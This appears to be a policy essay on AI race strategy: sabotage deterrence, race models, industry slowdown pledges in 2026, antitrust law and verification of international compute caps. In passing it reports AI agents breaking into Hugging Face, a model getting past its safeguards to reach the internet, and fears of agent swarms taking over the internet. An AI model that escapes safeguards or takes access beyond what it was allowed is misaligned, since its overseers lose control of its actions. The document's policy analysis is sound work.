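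Attackers also risk retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China believed that, it might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. American planners may want to strengthen this fear of retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for the United States to commit to responses such as sanctions if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The detailed plan would be largely secret, and the public version would be deliberately vague. Such a policy would help protect Magma from theft, but it would also make China's threat of sabotage under MAIM less believable.

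Most people now see training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the danger. They observe that threatening mutual nuclear destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But people changed their minds only after nuclear weapons had been built and used on two cities, and a recursion might not give such a clear warning.

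### Could the conflict stay limited?

A government that fears an attack on its AI projects may decide to attack first. Arnold describes how each side could conclude that the other will strike once it believes superintelligence is close, so waiting means losing. Rehman and colleagues at RAND foresaw "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides studying each other's projects almost to the point of paranoia.

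Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an act of sabotage, because the risk of losing a project is a deterrent whoever causes the loss. But they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. Anonymous sabotage is a poor warning, because when a training run fails, the developer may blame its own engineers and carry on, or its government may blame the wrong country. The warning is clear only if the victim can trace the attack, and the victim can then retaliate.

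*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that the countries share, such as misuse and loss of control.

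In Root's simplest game, both sides carry out sabotage. This is a gloomy result for MAIM, in which the threat of sabotage is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary. A model's result depends on the payoffs its author chooses, so it can't show what governments will do. But this one suggests that convincing both governments of the risk of losing control would do more for peace than convincing them that the winner takes everything.

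### Why nuclear deterrence is different

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A country that launches its missiles can't destroy all of the enemy's, so it expects to suffer terrible damage in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*,

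where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, *D* is the damage if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of making the attempt. With *I* at 10 and *D* at 1,000, winning has to be worth about 122 if the strike works nine times in ten, and 9,100 if it works one time in ten. As long as retaliation is nearly certain, almost nothing is worth a first strike, and both sides can safely wait.

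In the same model, waiting isn't safe for the follower in a race to build human-level AI. If the leader succeeds, the follower loses everything and can't retaliate, and if the leader loses control, the follower suffers the catastrophe too. So greater danger doesn't restrain the follower as it does in the nuclear case.

Wildeford and Delaney list other differences from nuclear deterrence. Countries can see missiles coming, usually know who launched them, and can be confident that their own will get through, but none of this clearly holds for AI sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, because it stops a dangerous project from succeeding rather than punishing an attack afterwards. They compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr sees this preventive approach as the problem with MAIM. He argues that the Cold War stayed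 peaceful because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first an official policy.

All this matters less if superintelligence can't overcome nuclear deterrence. In an interview from 80000_Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that it probably won't. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find every one of the enemy's missile submarines at the same moment, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and navies design them to be quiet. States can also hide missile launchers on land in tunnels or among decoys, which are cheap and need no advanced AI.

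Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons a more plausible route, though it might only delay retaliation. No government could test such an attack on the real network without risking a nuclear war. A president would have to launch hundreds of missiles relying on an AI system that had never done this before, knowing that even a surviving 5% of the enemy's arsenal could do enormous damage.

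If they are right, a country that falls behind in AI can still refuse the leader's worst demands, as Russia can resist the United States despite having an economy one-fifteenth the size. That country then has much less reason to start a war over a data centre. This makes an attack on Magma less likely, but it also weakens the threat that was supposed to restrain Magma's reckless rivals. Submarines also don't protect against loss of control, because a runaway AI system may have no country to retaliate against.

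Winter-Levy and Lalwani also warn that if AI improves faster than governments can update their defences, a country's weapons may be vulnerable for a year or two even if they are secure in the long run. That country might attack an AI project because it fears such a period, whether or not the fear is justified.

### Surviving sabotage instead of threatening it

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single breakthrough would give one country complete control. His plan therefore relies on good intelligence-gathering, keeping up in AI and, above all, resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a similar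 case for an AI industry that can survive an attack. A rival has less reason to strike first if it knows the strike will achieve little.

Mazarr's plan would protect Magma better than MAIM would, but it would protect reckless projects just as well. If China dispersed and hid its data centres, other countries would find it harder to see or stop a dangerous Chinese project, and the same goes for an American one. The plan is therefore best suited to a world where dangers build slowly enough for people to respond. If a single project could cause an irreversible catastrophe, promising to leave it alone would be a mistake.

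Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to happen. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, though they are one researcher's guesses and he treats them as largely independent. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China carries out such attacks, whether or not the United States then backs down. A leading American project that took these estimates seriously would have more reason to prepare for sabotage than to rely on it for protection.

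## Can rival companies agree to slow down or share safety work?

Magma can't lawfully sabotage a rival, but it could offer to share its safety research, offer a stake in its profits, or propose that both companies wait. Whether the rival accepts will depend partly on how much it minds losing to Magma.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

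A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards its rivals. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the rival, since that is its chance of success. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). So it holds back as long as

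*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and *e* at 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. The leader would like to be safer, but if it chose 0.5, the rival could win with a level just under 0.3 and would prefer that to losing. If *e* falls to 0.25 and the lead stays the same, the leader can choose a level of 0.8, which reduces the chance of disaster to 20%.

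The model assumes that every developer knows how dangerous each shortcut is. Real developers disagree about the danger, and one that underestimates it will take more shortcuts than the model predicts. The model also ends when one developer wins, whereas Magma's rivals will keep releasing AI systems after Magma has released its own.

### When knowing who is ahead makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table shows results from their formulas for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and *μ*. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more relative to shortcuts.

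| *e* | *μ* | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of safety for every situation. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut back on safety, and two random capabilities are more often close than far apart. The last row shows an exception in which the teams are less hostile and full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, though knowing nothing is still safer.

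AI developers can't avoid learning how their models compare, because they test their own models and anyone can compare published benchmark scores. But they can choose what to tell each other. For hostile rivals, the finding is a reason to share safety methods but not training plans or the test results of unreleased models.

A later model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, gives less reason for optimism about what a large lead can do. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, lists the four factors that determine the model's outcome: the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. Both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the fourth case, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the follower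 races to catch up.

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no such case, because a rival that is far enough behind gives up, but Magma can't count on its rivals doing that. According to the column, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not when its chips are cut off. If that is right, Magma should show its rivals the evidence that has frightened it, such as records of its own models misbehaving.

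### Lowering the stakes and the price of safety

Magma can lower a rival's *e* by giving it part ownership of Magma or a contract for part of Magma's future profits, because the rival then loses less if Magma finishes first. A merger lowers *e* further and also removes a competitor. In the race model, with *e* and *μ* both at 1 and everyone's capabilities known, the risk is 83% with five teams and 67% with two.

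Money can reduce only the part of *e* that comes from financial interests. A dividend from Magma's victory would do little to reconcile a founder who thinks its managers have bad values, or a government that wants its own country to have the best AI. Karnofsky points out that some developers are glad to race, which is a reason to expect *e* to stay high for them whatever Magma offers.

Sharing safety methods changes how much precautions lower a team's score. Suppose a new method halves that reduction, so that the score is *c* − *s*/2. If both teams have the method, the leader can maintain a safety level of 2Δ/*e*, twice the level without it. With Δ at 0.2 and *e* at 0.75, the level rises from 0.27 to 0.53. If the leader keeps the method to itself, it can maintain 0.8, because precautions still lower its rival's score by the full amount. So a leader that cared only about the first powerful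 system would keep the method secret. Magma also has to worry about the systems its rivals release later, so it usually has good reason to share.

Magma should be more careful about sharing methods that also make models more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is then trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Safety researchers helped develop this method, which then helped turn language models into popular products. If Magma gave a rival a similar improvement, it would lose some of Δ. It would give away much less by sharing a test for deceptive behaviour or a description of how criminals have been getting past its filters.

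### Promises to help, and promises to wait

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

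In the race model, a rival that kept this promise would behave as though its *e* were zero, so the leader could take every precaution. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the leader's values were good enough and whether the leader was close enough to success, and it would have to do so when it had the most to lose by stopping. Its investors would have an obvious reason to object. When the leading companies discussed slowing down in 2026, OpenAI offered to match one of Anthropic's safety measures, a much smaller commitment than helping Anthropic to win.

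Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now promises to delay dangerous work only if it is significantly ahead of its competitors, and only until it either has a strong argument that it has contained the risk or has used up its lead.

There is a reasonable argument for pausing only when far ahead, because a developer that stops with a reckless rival right behind it lets the rival win. But if every company adopted this rule, at most one could be far enough ahead to pause, and in a close race none would be. According to the race model, shortcuts are most tempting when the race is close. A promise to pause if named rivals also paused would suit a close race better, but the rivals would have to agree, and somebody would have to check that they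 had all stopped.

### The attempt to slow down in 2026

In July, an open letter by AI company employees called for "pacing" the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

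Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to study current models, but he did not want companies to stop training altogether.

His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they could check how it trained its models and report incidents. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some of this would be legally difficult. The third step was international agreement, including with authoritarian governments.

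Rivals responded within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to use the same kind of evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

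Musk's support soon looked weaker. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would limit misuse by customers, but a company could still lose control of the model or use it to build a stronger one.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want a court order against the alleged agreement and three times their losses in damages. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

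The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public. Amodei wrote in an essay that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. At the end of October, the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could take its part of the dispute to private arbitration (Koenig 2026, Law360).

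### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team would check that the controls worked, an outside auditor or evaluator would also assess them, and a board committee would oversee everyone involved.

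None of these four promises requires a company to slow down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. One company could therefore hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one without either breaking its promises.

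Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The developers of the leading Chinese open-weight models are also not part of it.

### The delay of 30 November

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. This was the first clear slowdown for which he gave dates. He also wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he set out what he wanted in a federal law.

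Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises how he said Anthropic was using the time. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay would slow the company by less than the full six weeks.

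Even so, Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If Anthropic were four months ahead of a rival that kept working at full speed, a six-week delay would use up about a third of its lead. Anthropic would keep its whole lead if the rival waited too, which is why a company that wants to be careful would like its competitors to accept the same limits.

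Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model to help make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the rate at which AI improves AI, but Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed people's. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the same article, a company would have to prove its safeguards for one level of capability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people could see and understand what a model was doing.

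OpenAI suggested measuring a model's level by its perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Companies could easily evade a limit that each measures in its own way. Amodei wants government bodies or licensed auditors to test models and regulators to be able to block dangerous ones, while OpenAI did not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

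OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got past its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's delay is meant to prevent a failure rather than respond to one.

Google DeepMind also called for strict limits on 30 November, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The three companies asked for limits on the same day, but Grande (2026) describes the Anthropic and OpenAI leaders as making their calls separately, each pointing to their own company's pauses, so the timing may not reflect an agreement.

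### What had anyone checked by December?

On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. CNA (2026) quotes the White House as saying that by 31 December the companies would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce their internal controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim to" have their board committees meet by then. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still called the accord "nonbinding".

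| Measure | Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Anthropic says its evaluators have begun work |
| Slower training | Anthropic, a delay of at least six weeks | Anthropic says it has postponed pretraining |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic, 14 days | Anthropic has announced the rule as an experiment |
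| Internal team and outside auditor | All six signatories | Due on 31 December |
| Minimum standards for controls | All six signatories | Due on 31 January 2027 |

The evidence that anyone has slowed down comes mainly from the companies themselves. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but a long gap between releases could mean careful testing, a failed training run or a secret model that the company uses only internally. An embedded evaluator could tell which by looking at what the company's chips were running. The deadlines for hiring auditors are much easier to check, but meeting them doesn't show that a company has slowed down.

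The auditor's independence matters too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm with a contract that large would have a lot to lose by embarrassing its client. Amodei gave bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but they answer to the government, unlike the auditors that banks hire and pay.

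Evaluators could also help with the information problem in the race model. If two companies agreed to wait, each would want proof that the other had stopped, but showing each other their training runs could reveal who was ahead. An evaluator with access to both could confirm that neither had started a run, while keeping the capabilities of each company's models secret from the other.

Amodei thinks a leader can influence its rivals even without an agreement, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then take more interest in the practice because they want to hire such people too. He says this works almost every time once a few candidates have done it, though he isn't a neutral judge. Altman's quick promise to match the embedded evaluators is better evidence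 because it was public. But copying a six-week delay would be a bigger sacrifice for a rival, because a company can promise evaluators without slowing down.

A slowdown among the leaders could also help developers who have not joined. If the best American companies slow down by three months and a company such as Z.AI does not, their lead over it may shrink by up to three months. That would leave less time to patch software before attackers can use an open-weight model to exploit it. The lead would probably shrink by less, because followers learn from the leaders' models and papers and would have less to copy. Governments might bring foreign developers into an agreement, which companies can't do by themselves.

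### What does antitrust law allow?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is an agreement between competitors to produce less. An agreement to improve products more slowly can look similar, and a good motive doesn't automatically make it legal.

The law does not stop Magma from waiting on its own. Mondaq notes that each company can pace its own models, but that the legal concern is greater when competitors coordinate a slowdown. The consumers in the September lawsuit will need to show that the companies agreed to slow down, since companies may make similar decisions independently. Altman's approval of Amodei's essay is weak evidence of such an agreement. Weeks of private work between the companies could be stronger evidence, depending on what they discussed.

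Current and former US antitrust officials have been fairly relaxed about companies working together on safety, but suspicious of an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that anyone from a leading laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, also thought existing laws were enough and that they contained no exemption for AI.

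Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a model. In it, the two antitrust agencies said companies could usually share technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, because this information doesn't reveal prices, output or business plans to competitors. By analogy, Magma could tell a rival that a particular trick gets past safety filters, share a test for dangerous biology skills, or report that its agents had escaped. Sharing the planned release date of its next model, or its future spending on training, would be much riskier.

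This division suits the race model fairly well, because the information that most worries antitrust officials, such as capabilities and training plans, can also make hostile rivals take more risks. But an agreement to slow down has to be about speed, which competitors may not be able to negotiate without legal risk.

A company with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department has also considered new guidance on AI safety. But a letter or guidance covers only what the department will do. Only Congress can create an exemption from antitrust law, so private plaintiffs and state officials could still sue, although a court might find the department's view persuasive.

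Asking for a law is a safer way for companies to seek a joint slowdown. American courts generally protect competitors that lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. A law would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. Amodei called regulation of every leading American developer the most effective way to pace AI. Trump opposed a slowdown in September, but according to The Business Times, the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely.

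### Would the rules protect the public or the leaders?

The obvious worry about companies writing their own rules is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued that this usually happens. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that suited it. He also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

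The American Conservative makes the fullest version of the argument. Risk assessments and audits cost money, and a company as rich as Anthropic can pay for them more easily than a start-up can. The leaders could also save money by slowing down together. Each new generation of models costs much more to train than the last, so investors may more easily see a route to profit if the companies spend less on racing, as Semafor's Reed Albergotti observed. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay, although it also joined an important share index and received a favourable broker rating that day.

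Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a different objection. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but thinks this is a reason not to let the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's own company is in the lead. This is an argument for government regulation, and it is compatible with much of what Amodei proposed in November, provided that legislators write the rules.

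Rival companies may not agree to slow down or share safety work. UA.News reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October, and that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the bill's position on whether federal rules would override state rules. Amodei's November essay proposes federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed, and says that obeying them should not free a company from liability for harm. The episode gives some support to each side, because Anthropic helped write the proposed rules but public criticism made it promise changes.

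The economist Alex Tabarrok expected something like this. He replied to the critics that real capture usually takes years and happens mostly out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and most of them distrust the industry. When voters start to care about an issue, business loses some of its power over it. His reply is persuasive about the main principles of a law, but less so about technical details such as the definition of a frontier model, which few voters will ever read.

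The details also determine who would lose most. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would most hurt the company with the best model and give its competitors time to catch up, so it would be an odd proposal from a leader that only wanted to protect its position. But Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

Amodei would apply the new rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers part of the complaint about start-ups. He left regulators to set the threshold. A threshold high enough to exempt every newcomer may also exempt a developer that is four months behind, takes few precautions and plans to publish its weights.

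## Can agreements between states be checked and enforced?

An American company's promise to slow down doesn't bind Z.AI, and neither does an American law. If a Chinese developer four months behind Magma planned to publish its weights, the Chinese government could stop it, but would probably want similar limits on American developers in return. Each government would then need to know whether the other was keeping the agreement.

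### An agency for AI

Karnofsky imagined Magma working with an International AI Agency, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The AI agency would track projects close to building transformative AI, encourage good safety practices, and speak out against dangerous projects or try to shut them down.

The agency could range from a private nonprofit that can inspect only the companies that invite it in, at its weakest, to a body that governments create by treaty and give legal authority, at its strongest. Even the nonprofit might have some influence, for example if firms that rent out computing power favoured developers it had endorsed. Karnofsky mostly imagined something in between, an agency that attracts excellent staff and gives such good advice that governments usually follow it. He didn't want a fixed list of events and responses, though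 a legislature could authorise its government in advance to act on the agency's advice.

Karnofsky reserved drastic measures for cases where someone is about to deploy a catastrophically dangerous system that neither better defences nor deals can contain. The agency would then advise governments, or order them if it had the authority, to suppress the project by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. An agency could at least offer a judgement from someone other than the frightened rival, which under MAIM decides for itself when to attack.

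Karnofsky pointed out that governments have suppressed dangerous technologies before, including nuclear weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These precedents are very different, since countries phased out the ozone-damaging chemicals without military force, helped by trade restrictions and money for poorer members. He also saw that a warning could backfire if a government responded by rushing to deploy its own system first. And he assumed that Magma and the agency both meant well and trusted each other, which makes the plan look easier than it would be.

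### What can an inspector measure?

Nuclear inspectors can take measurements that experts on both sides can check against an agreed standard, an advantage AI inspectors may lack. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the SS-20 and SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

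No instrument can measure whether an AI model is dangerous in this way. Researchers are trying to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods don't yet give evidence all experts would accept. A treaty that banned "unsafe models" would therefore lead to persistent disputes about which models were unsafe.

A limit on computing power avoids some of this difficulty, because chips are physical and inspectors can count them. Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level that several developers have probably already passed. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A developer with 100,000 of them would reach the cap in about a month. With 10,000 it would take nine and a half months, and with 1,000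 about eight years. So inspectors could ignore gaming computers and most universities, but they would have to find every site with several thousand chips.

### Checking a cap on training runs

Each government would start by declaring its large data centres and the chips in them. The United States and Russia exchanged similar lists of their nuclear missiles and bombers under New START, a treaty that allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and expired in February 2026. Chipmakers' sales records would provide a second count of the chips, but the governments would also need a register to track each chip when its owner sells or moves it.

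They would then have to look for undeclared chips. Satellites can spot the largest data centres, but 10,000 H100s need only about 15 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even the low end would be enough for a hidden site. Nvidia has developed software that can estimate which country a chip is in, but customers choose whether to install it.

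China also makes its own chips, which don't appear in American sales records. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks these chips are probably many years behind Nvidia's, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country can make up for slower chips by using more of them, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories too.

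A treaty can also let one country demand an inspection of a suspicious building in another. The treaty banning chemical weapons does this, but no member used the power in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another country strains diplomatic relations, and the accuser is embarrassed if the building turns out to be harmless.

At declared sites, inspectors have to find out what the chips were used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a hash of the model they are training. An inspector would later pick some chips at random and ask the developer for the code, data and saved copies of the model that explain their records. The inspector would then rerun a small part of the training and check whether the results matched.

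Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a tenth of the declared chips were working on a forbidden run, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share were one in a hundred, the sample would have to be 459. However, today's chips don't keep records of their work in a form that their owner can't alter, and inspectors would learn nothing about hidden chips by sampling declared ones.

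*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. People have exposed secret programmes that instruments missed. Western governments learned much of what they know about the Soviet biological weapons programme from scientists who defected.

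A developer won't want inspectors to copy its code, and its government may consider the code a military secret. One solution is a sealed computer inside the data centre that reruns the training and reports only whether the results match. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar idea around 2000, a device that would measure plutonium from a warhead and show only a green or red light. The host must be sure the device isn't leaking secrets, and the inspector must be sure the host hasn't rigged it to always show green. They could bring several identical devices and take one apart at random, but a hidden flaw in a computer is much harder to find than one in a simple detector.

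Finally, the governments have to decide what to do about a breach. A country that slightly exceeds a limit may have made a mistake, so the others would probably begin with questions and an extra inspection before cutting off chip supplies or imposing sanctions. The UN Security Council couldn't punish the United States or China, because each has a veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem by letting a single participant restore UN sanctions without a vote that others could veto. But Iran was much easier to sanction than the United States or China would be. Between those two, the most believable penalty is that the other side stops complying too. This would deter a government that values the agreement, but not one that would rather race, because it would then be free to do so.

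| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Sales records, nuclear precedents | A register that follows each chip |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites, spies, optional location software | Access to suspicious buildings and chip factories |
| Check what chips did | Methods for rerunning training | Records that owners can't alter |
| Protect secrets | Ways to report only a pass or a fail | A device that both sides trust |
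| Respond to a breach | Sanctions, export controls | Penalties that work against a superpower |

Governments could pass whistleblower laws fairly quickly. Monitoring devices would take longer, since engineers have to build them and let hostile experts try to fool them, but owners could attach them to existing chips. New security features inside chips would probably take years, because manufacturers have to redesign the chips and owners have to replace the old ones.

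Baker and colleagues concluded that states could "eventually" check compliance, but warned that many of the tools had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. Ben Harack and colleagues were more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which found that states could probably check many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. Even on this view, a leader that began building and testing the tools only after it was ahead would probably use up its lead before they were ready.

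### Why a fixed cap stops working

A fixed cap on operations does not reliably limit how dangerous a model can be, because developers need fewer operations over time to reach a given ability. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell to roughly a third of its previous level each year.

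If the computation needed to match a given model keeps falling to a third each year, then two years after the treaty a developer could match a model trained at the original cap with a ninth of the computation. The site with 10,000 chips would need about one month instead of nine and a half months, and it wouldn't be breaking the rule. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, which would mean inspecting more and more people, the problem Toner described.

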